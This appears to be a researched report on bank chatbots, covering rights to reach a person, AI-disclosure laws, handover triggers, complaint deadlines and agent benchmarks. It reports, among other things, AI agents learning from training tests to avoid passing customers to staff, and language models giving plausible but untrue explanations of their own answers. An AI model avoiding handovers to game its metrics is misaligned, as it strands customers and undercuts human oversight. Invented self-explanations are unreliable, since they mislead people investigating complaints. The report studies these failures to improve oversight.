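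The harm from missing a report also depends on the amount, so the threshold for flagging one can too. A bank could set a very low threshold for a $600 transfer and refund a $5 subscription without asking anyone.

When a message is unclear, the chatbot can ask, "Did you, or anyone you allowed to use your account, make this payment?" The question takes a few seconds and settles many doubtful cases without staff. Nandi and colleagues had good results from a similar question about which payment the customer meant. If the customer says no, the software should open a case dated from her first message. If she leaves without answering, it should still treat that message as a possible notice of an error and alert a person.

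*RL-ADA* (2026) trained a banking agent against simulated customers who disguised what they wanted. In one case, the customer says she "might have accidentally ordered two drinks", or that there could be some confusion with her payment. The agent passed her to a person, which the test marked as wrong. After retraining, it looked up her account and filed a dispute, which the test marked as right. At a real bank, the first response would be acceptable if the person recorded the notice. The second may be too quick, because there is no error if she did order two drinks. Asking how many she meant to buy would have helped more than either response.

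Detection may also depend on how a customer writes. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had AI models rewrite real US financial complaints in the styles of people of different ages, places, education and social status, with instructions to keep the facts the same. Three AI systems then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites changed a fact that mattered, but the inconsistency remained among those that passed a check. Priest tested decisions on remedies rather than the detection of notices, but a bank can use the same method to test detection by rewriting a few hundred known notices in several styles and counting how many its software still catches. Rewriting every message into one standard style first may not solve the problem, since it didn't make individual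 decisions more consistent in Priest's tests.

Missed notices are hard to count because nobody reads the conversations that raised no alert. At the higher threshold there are 98,310 such conversations, 300 of which contain notices, so a clerk who reads a random 1,000 would expect to find about three, too few to tell a good month from a bad one. Staff could more efficiently start with customers who later reported an error by phone or letter, and check whether they had already tried to tell the chatbot.

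## Passing a customer to a human

After software flags a disputed payment, a person usually has to take over, and many customers want to speak to one well before then. EU law gives customers a right to a person for some financial products. Most other rules only require a firm to disclose that its chatbot is a machine, which does little for a customer who can't reach a person.

### The EU right to human intervention

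The right to human intervention comes from Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which covers financial contracts that consumers make at a distance, for example in an app or by phone. It adds Article 16d to the EU's general law on consumer rights. Under paragraph 3 of that article, in the text adopted by the Council of the EU (2023), a customer of a firm that uses online tools can request and obtain human intervention before she signs the contract and, "in justified cases", afterwards. The firm must provide this in the same language as its pre-contract information.

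The recitals of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, name chatbots and robo-advice as examples of online tools. They say that before the contract, a customer should always be able to reach a person, free of charge, during the firm's business hours. After the contract, justified cases for reaching a person could include a renewal, major difficulties, or a need for more explanation of the terms, as long as the request doesn't burden the firm unduly.

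The European Union gave member states until 19 December 2025 to pass the necessary laws, which had to apply from 19 June 2026. A customer relies on her own country's version. If she complains that she couldn't reach a person, paragraph 4 puts the burden of proof on the firm, so a bank should log when each customer asked for a person and when one answered.

Paragraph 5 contains a large exception. Where another EU law on a particular financial service has its own rules on explaining contracts to customers, only those rules apply. The recitals name the directives on mortgages, investments and insurance sales. The new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (European Union, 2023), seems to belong on the list too, since it has an article headed "Adequate explanations". It applies from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). The right to a person therefore probably doesn't cover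 mortgages, investment funds or most personal loans, where a misunderstanding can cost customers the most. The right mainly helps people opening current and savings accounts.

When a lender's creditworthiness check involves automated processing, the borrower can have a person at the lender step in, according to the European Parliament's summary of the credit directive. That right covers only the check, so it doesn't apply when a chatbot explains the loan badly.

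Article 3(1b) also limits the rules to the initial agreement when that agreement leads to a series of operations. For example, the rules cover opening a bank account but not later deposits or withdrawals.

| Question | Right to a person under Article 16d? |
|---|---|
| "Which of your savings accounts should I open?" | Yes, before the contract |
| "What do the overdraft terms I agreed to mean?" | Probably, as a justified case |
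| "Where has my €600 transfer gone?" | Doubtful, because a transfer is an operation |
| "What would it cost me to leave this mortgage?" | No, because the mortgage directive applies |

The third answer is open to argument, since losing €600 may well be a major difficulty. There is no well-known ruling on the point.

Article 16e, on manipulative design, bars firms that sell financial services at a distance from running online interfaces that deceive customers or impair their ability to decide freely. It has no exception for mortgages or insurance. One of the three practices it lists is making a service harder to end than to start. A chatbot that keeps customers going in circles when they try to close an account would fit, although each country has to address only one of the three practices.

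In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, told them to let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for human intervention in its decisions, as far as practicable. Where a bank can't offer an opt-out, it should give customers a way to have a decision reviewed. This isn't limited to new contracts or to certain products, but "as far as practicable" gives banks a lot of discretion. Neither the UK nor the United States gives customers a general right of this kind, and the CFPB's order on live service applied only to Block.

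### Saying that the chatbot is a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required that people know when they are talking to an AI system. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change this date, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

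The duty falls on the "provider", the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A bank that buys a standard chatbot and configures it is generally not the provider. But PayTechLaw's *AI Act* (2026) notes that a bank may be one if it has a chatbot built and puts its own brand on it. Many banks do this, so it is safer for them to give the notice than to dispute who is responsible for it.

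The duty to tell customers they are dealing with AI applies to genuine two-way exchanges. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes software that merely provides automated responses, so the simplest scripted chatbots may fall outside the duty. Customers must get the notice at the start of the first interaction unless the use of AI is obvious, an exception the Commission reads narrowly.

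The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which don't bind courts, cover how firms should tell customers they are dealing with AI. According to PayTechLaw's summary, disclosing this in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the software an "assistant". A voice agent should say aloud at the start that it is AI. In long or sensitive conversations, such as financial advice or complaints, the firm may have to repeat the notice. An AI agent that contacts other people for a bank should also say which bank it represents.

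Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, written by lawyers at the firm Stibbe, says the AI notice is still due when a chatbot takes the first question and a clerk then takes over. No notice is due if a clerk uses AI suggestions but genuinely assesses them before replying, though it is still due if the clerk just pastes them in. A sensible chat window would announce each change, including the often forgotten one when the clerk finishes and the chatbot comes back.

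US states require less. The Maine Legislature (2025) requires a clear and conspicuous notice only where a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Its definition of a chatbot covers any software that simulates human conversation, so a scripted chatbot with a human name and photograph could also need a notice.

Under a 2025 Utah law, a business using generative AI has to disclose it only if the customer clearly asks, though a stricter rule applies to certain state-licensed occupations. A violation can cost up to $2,500, but a business is safe from enforcement over disclosure if the AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, by the law firm Wiley, describes a wave of newer laws on companion chatbots, which simulate relationships. Of the 12 such laws examined in Tech Policy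 Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers*, all but Hawaii's exempt chatbots used for business purposes, so most banks can ignore them.

A customer who types "Am I talking to a real person?" triggers Utah's disclosure duty, and she probably also wants to talk to a person. The best reply both answers truthfully and offers to transfer her to one.

### What 190 mystery shoppers found

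The best direct comparison of chatbots with staff in UK finance is the Lending Standards Board's *Customer outcomes in digital communication journeys* (2025). The Board, an independent body that oversees voluntary standards for lenders, reviewed 190 customer journeys at ten banks and lenders. Mystery shoppers posed as customers, contacted the firms by webchat with questions about their accounts or worries about money, and scored what happened. They dealt with a chatbot, a member of staff (live chat) or both.

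| Share of shoppers who | Chatbot | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conversation helpful or very helpful | 41% | 77% |
| Felt confident about the next steps | 54% | 82% |
| Felt that their circumstances were understood | 35% | 74% |
| Felt that signs of financial difficulty were picked up | 57% | 73% |
| Felt that signs of vulnerability were picked up | 31% | 50% |
| Felt better informed afterwards | 29% | 46% |

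The 35% figure comes from the Board's press release, as reported in Credit Connect's *Financial services providers’ webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs* (2025). The Board's report gives 65%, which is probably the share who did not feel understood.

The Board doesn't say how many of the 190 shoppers dealt with a chatbot. If half did, chance alone could produce gaps of about 13 points, so chance doesn't explain the gaps of 36 and 39 points. The 16-point gap on financial difficulty is less certain because probably only some of the shoppers raised the subject.

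The comparison is also somewhat biased against the chatbots. Customers typically had to start with one, so the live-chat group includes customers whom a chatbot successfully passed to a human, while those it failed to pass on stayed in the chatbot group. Many of the chatbots were menus with set replies, so the study is weak evidence about language models. However, 70% of the shoppers rated their confidence with technology at 10 out of 10, and less confident customers would probably have fared worse.

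Being able to type freely helped: about 89% of the excellent experiences allowed it, while 74% of the poor ones relied entirely on set options. But free typing doesn't help if the software can't interpret what the customer writes. In one of the Board's examples, a customer writes that he has just been made redundant and may struggle to make this month's payment. The chatbot asks him to try a few key words, and when he explains again, it suggests "make a payment". One shopper had to rephrase or choose from a list eight times before the chatbot offered to pass them to a person.

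Reaching a person didn't guarantee good help either, since half of live-chat users felt that signs of vulnerability went unaddressed. Across both channels, only 32% of shoppers trying to understand something about their account felt understood, compared with 63% of those with cost-of-living worries. Some firms had set up cost-of-living helplines, so both staff and software could direct people to them.

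### When to hand over

A firm has to decide in advance what should make the chatbot pass a customer to a human. Five triggers cover most of what can go wrong.

| Trigger | Typical message | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A request | "Agent", "Can I talk to someone?" | Transfer at once, with at most one question to choose the right team |
| Distress or vulnerability | "My husband died and I can't find his account" | Transfer to trained staff |
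| Suspected fraud | "Someone from the bank told me to move my savings" | Stop the payment, then transfer ahead of the queue |
| Repeated failure | The same question in new words | Transfer after the second failed answer |
| A dispute | "I didn't make this payment" | Open a case dated from this message, then transfer if the bank needs more facts |

Many firms have the chatbot reply to a request for a human with "I can probably help, what's it about?" Asking once is reasonable, because the software can use the answer to choose between the mortgage team and the card team. The question becomes a doom loop when the software won't transfer the customer until she gives an answer it can interpret. Even if she replies "just get me a person", the chatbot should transfer her to a general queue.

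Repeated failure is the easiest handoff trigger to automate. Customers who rephrase a question usually add few new facts, so a chatbot that has misunderstood them twice will probably do so again. The Board describes a chatbot that asked whether its reply had answered the question. When the customer chose "no", it apologised and said a live agent would be available within about a minute. This worked even though the customer could only pick from set options.

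Vulnerability is much harder to detect, but Stevens reports that some banks in her charity's mystery shopping identified signs of it and got customers to the right team more quickly. Linklaters says vulnerable customers are the customers most at risk when automation removes human contact.

When fraud is suspected, the chatbot should hold the payment before it passes the customer to the fraud team, because she can lose her savings in the first minute of waiting. Criminals also coach victims on what to type, so a message such as "No, it's fine, I meant to send it" shouldn't release a payment that the bank's systems have flagged as suspicious.

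### What the clerk receives

A bad handover makes the customer start again. The clerk needs the customer's first message word for word, the time she sent it, and the reason the software transferred her. The clerk also needs to know whether the customer has logged in, because a criminal could be impersonating her, and what the chatbot told her. If it gave her an early-repayment charge of 1% when the true figure is 3%, a clerk who can't see that answer won't know to correct it. The clerk also needs to know about any changes an AI agent has made or started to make to the account.

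A language model can summarise all this in a few lines, and busy staff will read the summary first. But it may reduce "I need to leave my mortgage because my hours have been cut" to "customer asks about early repayment", omitting the cut in hours, which matters more. The full conversation should therefore appear below the summary. In the earlier case of the $600 theft, passing a timestamp to the clerk would have kept the bank from dating the investigation 16 days late.

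The customer should stay in the same channel if possible. In one of the Board's examples, a customer works through a menu to ask for a person, and the chatbot gives him a phone number that is answered from 9 to 5. If a call is unavoidable, the chatbot can give him a reference that lets the clerk pull up the conversation.

### Out of hours

Chatbots do the most work when no staff are available, so many requests for a person come when the office is closed. The EU directive requires firms to provide a person only during business hours, but EU payment law requires that customers be able to report lost and stolen cards at any time, although software may take the report. A bank whose app sends money at 2 a.m. needs some fraud staff working then, or at least a chatbot that can block the card and the password without them.

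Other matters can wait if the chatbot tells the customer that they will have to. It should say when staff return, offer a time for a call and keep the conversation so that the customer doesn't have to repeat herself. "An agent will be with you shortly" is false if the team has gone home. One of the Board's shoppers kept checking for three and a half hours before live chat opened.

A dispute typed to a chatbot at night needs to be dated that night, even if a human doesn't see it until morning. Dating a stolen-card report the next morning could move a US customer from the $50 tier of liability to the $500 tier.

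### How containment targets create doom loops

The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without a handover to a human, so a customer who gives up raises it as much as one whose problem the chatbot solved.

Suppose a bank's chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day. It solves 6,000 problems, staff take over 2,500 conversations, and 1,500 customers leave without an answer. The containment rate, the share of conversations that never reach staff, is 75%. A manager with a target of 85% then moves the "speak to a person" button two menus deeper, and 1,000 customers who would have reached staff give up. The bank meets its target, but the chatbot still solves 6,000 problems and 2,500 customers now leave without an answer.

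A doom loop can arise at such a bank without anyone wanting one. Each extra "Could you rephrase that?" looks like another chance for the chatbot to succeed and raises the containment figure on the dashboard. A supplier that charges per contained conversation also has an incentive to keep customers with the chatbot. AI agents can learn to avoid handovers too, if the test used in training counts a handover as a failure, as RL-ADA's did.

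A better main measure is the share of problems solved, which in this example is 60% both before and after the change. A bank can estimate it by counting customers who don't contact the bank again about the same matter within, say, a week, whether by chat, phone, letter or at a branch. This count includes people who gave up, so staff also need to read a random sample of the conversations that customers didn't follow up.

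The bank should also track how long customers wait between first asking for a person and getting a reply from one, and include those who never got a reply. If 80 customers wait two minutes and 20 give up, averaging only the 80 makes the service look excellent. Reading a sample of transcripts shows how often the software missed a trigger for passing the customer to a person, and how often a clerk asked for something the customer had already typed.

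These measures would favour a chatbot that passed every customer to staff immediately, which would be pointless. Measuring the cost per solved problem, including staff time, guards against that.

### Staffing the handovers

If a bank's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day, and each one handed to a clerk takes nine minutes, handing over 15% of them requires 37.5 clerks a day and costs $13,500. Handing over 25% requires 62.5 clerks and costs $22,500. These figures assume that a clerk works an eight-hour shift, spends six hours of it with customers and costs $45 an hour.

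| | 15% handed over | 25% handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Handovers a day | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Hours with customers | 225 | 375 |
| Clerks needed | 38 | 63 |
| Cost a day | About $13,500 | About $22,500 |

The bank saves $9 for each of the 1,000 customers a day who don't reach a person. That is $9,000 a day, or roughly $3.3 million a year, which is why containment targets are tempting. The saving is real if the chatbot solves their problems, but it shrinks quickly if the bank has only hidden the button for reaching a person. If half of these customers phone instead and talk for nine minutes, the saving falls by half. If one in 25 was reporting an error, and a missed report costs $225 on average, the bank and its customers together lose as much as the original saving.

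The time saved is also smaller than the table suggests because the chatbot takes the easy questions. If the remaining 15% need 12 minutes each, they take 300 hours, and half of the expected saving disappears. Good notes from the chatbot can win back some of that time. If they save one minute on each of 2,500 handovers, they free about 42 hours a day, the work of seven clerks.

Handovers are not spread evenly through the day. If 12% of the day's conversations arrive in the busiest hour, there are 180 handovers in that hour at the lower rate and 300 at the higher one, enough to keep 27 and 45 clerks, respectively, talking without a pause. Because customers arrive in bunches, answering about 85% of them within a minute would take 32 and 51 clerks by the usual call-centre formula (Erlang C).

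The worst outcome comes from planning for a 15% handoff rate and getting 25%. The 32 clerks can finish about 213 conversations in the hour, but 300 customers arrive. At the end of the hour, 87 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait about 24 minutes.

### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

Commonwealth Bank of Australia seems to have misjudged how many customer-service staff it would need after introducing a voice bot. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 jobs, saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the matter to Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer calls. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, admitting that it had not properly considered everything relevant and that the jobs were not redundant.

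The bank's own figure was a weak basis for the decision. At nine minutes each, 2,000 calls a week take 300 hours, or the work of about ten clerks on the assumptions above. Calls would have had to average 40 minutes to account for 45 jobs. The bank may have had other reasons for the number, and neither side published the call records needed to settle whether demand was rising.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went much further with automation. In February 2024 it said that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and had done the work of 700 full-time agents. That is around 150 conversations per agent per working day, compared with about 40 for a clerk who spends nine minutes on each. Many of the conversations must have been very short, so the total is a poor measure of how many difficult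 ones the software resolved.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting remote staff so that customers could always choose to speak to a person. It kept its AI assistant, though headlines called the change a retreat from AI, and by late 2025 it claimed that the software did the work of more than 850 agents.

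## Handling complaints when a chatbot is involved

Suppose the mortgage borrower from the earlier examples switches lender because her bank's chatbot told her the early-repayment charge would be £1,500, and the bank then charges her £4,500. She reopens the chat and types, "You told me £1,500." In the UK and Australia, this is a complaint that the bank must investigate and answer by a deadline, even though she hasn't asked for anything or used the word "complaint".

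### What counts as a complaint

The FCA defines a complaint as any spoken or written expression of dissatisfaction with a financial service, justified or not, in which the customer alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. Australia's conduct regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), looks instead at whether the customer explicitly or implicitly expects a response. Under ASIC's *Regulatory Guide 271* (2020), the customer doesn't have to put the complaint in writing or call it a complaint. ASIC reissued the guide in September 2021 with mostly technical changes (*Summary of changes to RG 271 Sept 2021*, 2021).

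| Message to the chatbot | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| "What is this £35 for?" | No, it is a question | No |
| "You told me £1,500" (after paying £4,500) | Yes, she alleges a loss | Yes, she implies that she wants an answer |
| "An hour with this bot and I still can't block my card" | Probably, if the inconvenience is material | Yes |
| "This assistant is useless" | Probably not, unless it cost her something | Yes, if she expects a reply |
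| A one-star rating with no comment | No | No, ASIC excludes survey feedback |

Someone who grumbles in a live chat usually does expect a reply, so the Australian definition covers more of what people type to chatbots.

Many firms use software to sort conversations into categories such as "inquiry" and "feedback". ASIC tells firms not to use those labels for a complaint merely because the customer made it orally, the firm thinks it has no merit, or the firm has already made a goodwill payment. The firm's deadline for handling the complaint runs from the customer's message, not from the day somebody refers it to the complaints team.

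### Deadlines and final responses

The UK limits below come from the FCA's *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules*, as updated on 1 June 2026.

| | UK, most complaints | UK, payments and e-money | Australia, most complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Promptly, in writing | Promptly, in writing | Within 24 hours or one business day, or as soon as practicable |
| Final answer | 8 weeks | 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional circumstances | 30 calendar days |
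| Simpler procedure if the firm settles it within | 3 business days | 3 business days | 5 business days |
| Where the customer goes next | Financial Ombudsman Service | Financial Ombudsman Service | Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) |

If the borrower complained on Monday 5 October 2026, her bank would have until 30 November to answer. For a complaint about a transfer that went to the wrong account, the deadline would be 26 October. If a customer raises both matters in one message, the bank can answer in two parts, but the FCA also lets it apply the shorter limit to everything, which is harder to get wrong. UK acknowledgements must now include the deadline, so software that sends them has to classify the complaint correctly first.

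In its final response, a UK firm accepts the complaint, offers a remedy without accepting it, or rejects it with reasons. It must also tell the customer that she can go to the ombudsman, and enclose the ombudsman's leaflet and web address. If the firm can't give a final response within eight weeks, it must explain why, and she can then go to the ombudsman. For payment complaints, the final response must be on paper unless she has agreed to another durable medium, meaning one she can keep and reread. A chat message that disappears when she closes the app would not qualify.

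An Australian case from 2026, the first contested judgment on ASIC's complaint rules, is relevant to firms that automate complaint letters. Telstra Super, a pension fund, had sent members a standard delay notice that said only that its investigation was continuing. The Federal Court held that a firm can rely on the exception for delays only if it considers why that particular complaint is late and gives the reasons, according to Ashurst's *Cause for Complaint?*. The fund also argued that it had in effect settled 18 complaints within five business days even though its own system didn't show them as closed, but the judge rejected this. She did not accept ASIC's wider claim that the fund had too few complaints staff, because the standard did not require perfection.

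A language model could easily write a delay notice that sounds specific to each customer. The notice would read better than Telstra Super's template, but it wouldn't meet the rule if nobody had considered why the complaint was delayed.

### The United States

No general federal rule requires US financial firms to treat every expression of dissatisfaction as a complaint and answer it by a fixed date, and the country has no national financial ombudsman. Error notices and written reports of errors to mortgage servicers have their own deadlines. A customer whose bank doesn't resolve her complaint can submit it through the CFPB's online portal. Under its long-standing procedure, the bureau passes the complaint to the firm and expects a response within 15 calendar days, or a final one within 60 if the firm needs longer. The bureau doesn't decide who is right or award money. Bank examiners also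 consider how a bank responds to complaints when they rate its compliance.

A customer who uses the portal has already labelled her message as a complaint, so nobody has to detect it. A complaint typed to a bank's chatbot doesn't reach the portal unless she files it again there, and a bank that misses it might face no consequences until an examiner samples its conversations. The CFPB also plans to cut back its public complaint database, so the public will see less. ASIC, by contrast, began publishing complaint figures for each firm in March 2026, as Ashurst reported.

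### What software can do at each step

Neither the FCA nor ASIC expressly requires a person to decide a complaint. The right-hand column below is therefore a judgement about where mistakes would do the most harm.

| Step | Software can | A person should |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Flag dissatisfaction and record the time of the first message | Read a sample of the conversations it didn't flag |
| Acknowledge | Send the notice at once, with the deadline | Take over urgent cases, such as domestic abuse or serious illness |
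| Investigate | Collect the transcript, account records, terms and similar complaints | Weigh conflicting evidence and speak to the customer |
| Decide | Approve small refunds that give the customer all she asked for | Make every rejection and partial offer |
| Explain | Draft the letter | Check each reason against the file |
| Point to the ombudsman | Insert fixed text | Update the text when the rules change |
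| Fix the cause | Group similar complaints | Decide what to change and whom to repay |

The investigation is the easiest step to automate badly. The FCA's *DISP 1.4 Complaints resolution rules* require firms to investigate "competently, diligently and impartially". Software that checks the borrower's 1% figure against the outdated guide it came from will recommend rejecting her complaint. The investigator, human or not, needs to start from the mortgage agreement she signed.

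Firms must assess complaints consistently, so if software approves refunds, ordinary code rather than a language model should calculate the amount. Otherwise the amount may vary with the customer's writing style, as decisions about money sometimes did in Priest's tests.

Automatic refunds can also hide a problem. If the chatbot refunds a wrongly described £12 fee to everyone who objects, each customer leaves satisfied and nobody corrects the description. The firm should still record each case as a complaint and note its cause.

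### ServiceBench: seven models and a $200 limit

Few researchers have tested whether a language model can handle a complaint conversation from start to finish. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this called ServiceBench, with 2,500 scenarios based on real complaints that customers made on the social network X to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery companies.

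In each scenario, one language model plays the customer and another plays the service agent. The customer model has the whole story but reveals it gradually, depending on how the agent responds. The agent sees only the company's record and what the customer has told it so far, and it can offer up to $200 as goodwill. The conversation ends when the customer accepts a resolution or gives up. GPT-5 then scores the conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how well it ran the process and how fair the outcome was.

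These are simple averages of the published results for the five industries.

| Model | Score out of 5 | Customers who agreed | Average goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.65 | 89% | $41 |
| GPT-5 | 3.58 | 96% | $48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.10 | 89% | $58 |
| GPT-4o | 2.96 | 78% | $44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.75 | 58% | $38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.54 | 76% | $13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.43 | 57% | $39 |

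Spending more did not reliably produce better handling: Qwen3-32B was the most generous but came third. Llama 3.3 70B got three-quarters of its customers to agree while offering very little, but its low score suggests that many of them accepted poor outcomes. A firm that counted only agreements would rank it well above Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The most striking problem was that the models offered money too early. Qwen3-32B made its first goodwill offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had told about 19% of their story. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made its first offer in its first reply in 31% of conversations and in its second reply in another 48%. When the models had the full story from the beginning, they scored better on all three measures and spent slightly more.

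Much of this seems fixable. Adding a written procedure raised GPT-5's score from 3.45 to 3.92 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 3.50 to 3.90. Examples of past cases helped less, and adding them to the procedure gave lower scores than the procedure alone. Ng and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on good complaint handling, which raised its score from 2.95 to 3.58 and cut its average goodwill from $86 to $45. Most of the seven models were over a year old by October 2026, so newer ones may well do better without such help.

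An early offer is riskier at a bank than at a restaurant. An agent might offer the mortgage borrower £200 before learning that the wrong answer had cost her £1,700, and she might accept because she doesn't know her loss either. Under rules in force since 1 October 2026, the UK ombudsman may dismiss a complaint that a full and final settlement has resolved. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) makes an exception where a firm's poor behaviour led the customer to accept less than she was entitled to. If a chatbot made the offer before asking about her loss, she would have a good argument for that exception.

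ServiceBench can't show how the same models would do with a bank's customers. It includes no financial firms, no human staff for comparison, and none of a real company's systems or full policies. Its simulated customers have already filed a formal complaint when the conversation starts, so the test skips the capture step, where a bank's chatbot may fail first. People with experience in service work rated the simulated customers 4.12 out of 5 for realism, so the conversations look plausible, but real customers might not accept the same offers. The test also doesn't cover customers who change their minds later, for example after checking a bank statement.

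The choice of simulator and judge also affected the results. All four models that judged the same conversations put GPT-5 first, but Gemini's score rose from 2.73 to 3.23 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the customer instead of GPT-5, so the order of the top two means little. Ng and colleagues strongly discourage using the benchmark to justify fully automated complaint handling without human oversight.

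### The transcript as evidence

When a customer complains about something a chatbot told her, the bank usually has the best evidence, which is the transcript. In the UK, the ombudsman can ask the bank for it, and since March 2026 FCA guidance has made explicit that full cooperation includes complying with such requests. Complaints take over three weeks longer on average to reach a first assessment when key information arrives late, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The simplest way for the bank to avoid this delay is to send the customer the transcript with its final response.

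A transcript should include the links, warnings and buttons that were on the customer's screen as well as the words, because the bank may want to argue that she ignored a warning. For a voice agent, the bank also needs the recording, since transcription software can get a percentage wrong.

Staff often investigate by asking the chatbot the same question again. If it now answers 3% instead of the 1% the borrower reported, they may conclude that the borrower misremembered. But if the chatbot makes this mistake in one of every 50 answers on average, someone who asks 20 times still has a 67% chance of never seeing it. Failing to reproduce an answer is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot never gave it. Asking the chatbot why it said 1% is no better, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

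Under the FCA's *DISP 1.9 Complaints record rule*, a firm must keep most complaint records for three years. The rule doesn't cover conversations that might lead to complaints later. Customers can generally go to the UK ombudsman up to six years after the event, and sometimes later if they couldn't have known about the problem. If a borrower got a wrong answer in 2026 and complained in 2029, a bank that deletes its chats after a year would have no record of the conversation to support either side.

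Data-protection law, however, bars firms from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. A reasonable compromise is to keep conversations about charges, eligibility and disputes for at least six years and delete those about branch opening times much sooner.

### Finding the other customers

A wrong answer that a chatbot repeats is what ASIC calls a systemic issue, one that affects or could affect more than one consumer. Australian firms must analyse their complaints for such issues, and once they confirm one, ASIC expects them to identify the affected customers and put things right. If AFCA finds a systemic issue while handling a complaint, it must report the issue to a regulator within 15 days. UK firms must also look for recurring problems behind their complaints and remedy them.

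Suppose staff find that the chatbot quoted a borrower a 1% early repayment charge because it used an outdated guide. They search its past answers for "1%" and find 150 conversations, but this misses answers that said "one per cent" or gave the charge only in pounds. They then search for every conversation in which the chatbot retrieved that guide and find 600. Reading them at four minutes each takes 40 hours and turns up 240 wrong answers. Account records show that 30 of those customers then repaid early. If each lost £1,700, the bank owes £51,000, although only one of them complained.

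The other 210 haven't acted yet, so a message with the correct figure may prevent their losses. Customers who got too high a figure from the chatbot are harder to help, because some of them will have stayed with an expensive mortgage and their account records show nothing unusual. If the mistake came from the model and not from a document, staff have no guide to search for and have to check every conversation on the subject.

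### How an ombudsman decides

If the bank rejects her complaint, the borrower can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, normally within six months. Under section 228 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, *Determination under the compulsory jurisdiction* (2021), the ombudsman must decide the complaint by what they consider "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case" and give written reasons. The decision binds the bank if the borrower accepts it in time, and she can still sue if she rejects it.

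No well-known published ombudsman decision in the UK or Australia deals with a chatbot's wrong answer, so the best guide is how ombudsmen treat ordinary misinformation. In court, a customer would have to prove each element of negligent misrepresentation, including carelessness. An ombudsman can uphold her complaint without finding the bank legally liable, because the test also includes standards that are not law. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in 2024, according to HSF Kramer's *Fairness over formulas*. The Consumer Duty therefore counts in her favour.

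A court and an ombudsman would probably agree that her main loss is £1,700, because ombudsmen also usually try to put a customer where she would have been with the right information. But an ombudsman could award a modest sum for the distress of an unexpected £4,500 bill, even if she would have moved anyway, which a negligence claim for financial loss normally wouldn't include. Ombudsmen can also consider small losses. The Financial Ombudsman Service had proposed that it could dismiss complaints where the customer had suffered no "material" financial loss, but it removed the word after respondents objected that a small sum can matter a great deal to a poorer household.

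Since October 2026, the ombudsman's rules have said that it considers only standards that were relevant at the time of the event. These are the law, regulators' rules and guidance, industry codes and, where appropriate, good industry practice. A customer who got a wrong answer in March 2026 therefore could not rely on the FCA's examples of good AI practice from October 2026. She would have to show what careful banks were already doing in March.

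A bill now before Parliament would tie ombudsmen's decisions more closely to the FCA's rules, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising Redress Factsheet August 2026* (2026). The ombudsman would have to ask the FCA for its view when those rules are ambiguous. A dispute over how much testing a chatbot needed could be among the first to prompt such a request.

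## Testing before launch and checking in use

Whether a firm tested its chatbot enough depends on what its tests counted as success. Most published tests of AI agents check whether the agent reached the right result, such as opening a dispute over the correct payment. A regulated firm's chatbot must also follow the law in reaching that result, and agents that reach the right result often fail to do so.

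### The right result by the lawful steps

The two AI agents described earlier file the same dispute, and the bank's records look identical, but only one agent tells the customer about written confirmation. Yu and colleagues built CXBench, released in October 2026, to catch that difference. It has 120 tasks, 20 each in banking, insurance, telecommunications, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In each task, a language model plays the customer, and an AI agent uses tools to look up records and prepare forms for her.

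CXBench marks every conversation twice. One check compares the final records with what the customer wanted. The other compares the agent's steps with rules that Yu and colleagues drew from regulations and firms' usual procedures. Code checks the order of events, and an AI grader reads the conversation for what code can't judge, such as whether the agent promised an outcome it couldn't guarantee. If either the code or the grader finds a fault, the agent fails the check on steps.

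Seven models attempted every task once, for a total of 840 conversations. They reached the right result in 69.3% of conversations, but did so by the right steps in only 13.8%. The gap was widest in banking, where 132 of 140 conversations ended with the right result and only 8 of those also followed the right steps. A bank that checked only results would have been willing to launch most of these agents, and might have picked the wrong one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1 both reached the right result in 77.5% of their conversations, but GLM-5.1 did so by the right steps in 21.7%, compared with 13.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

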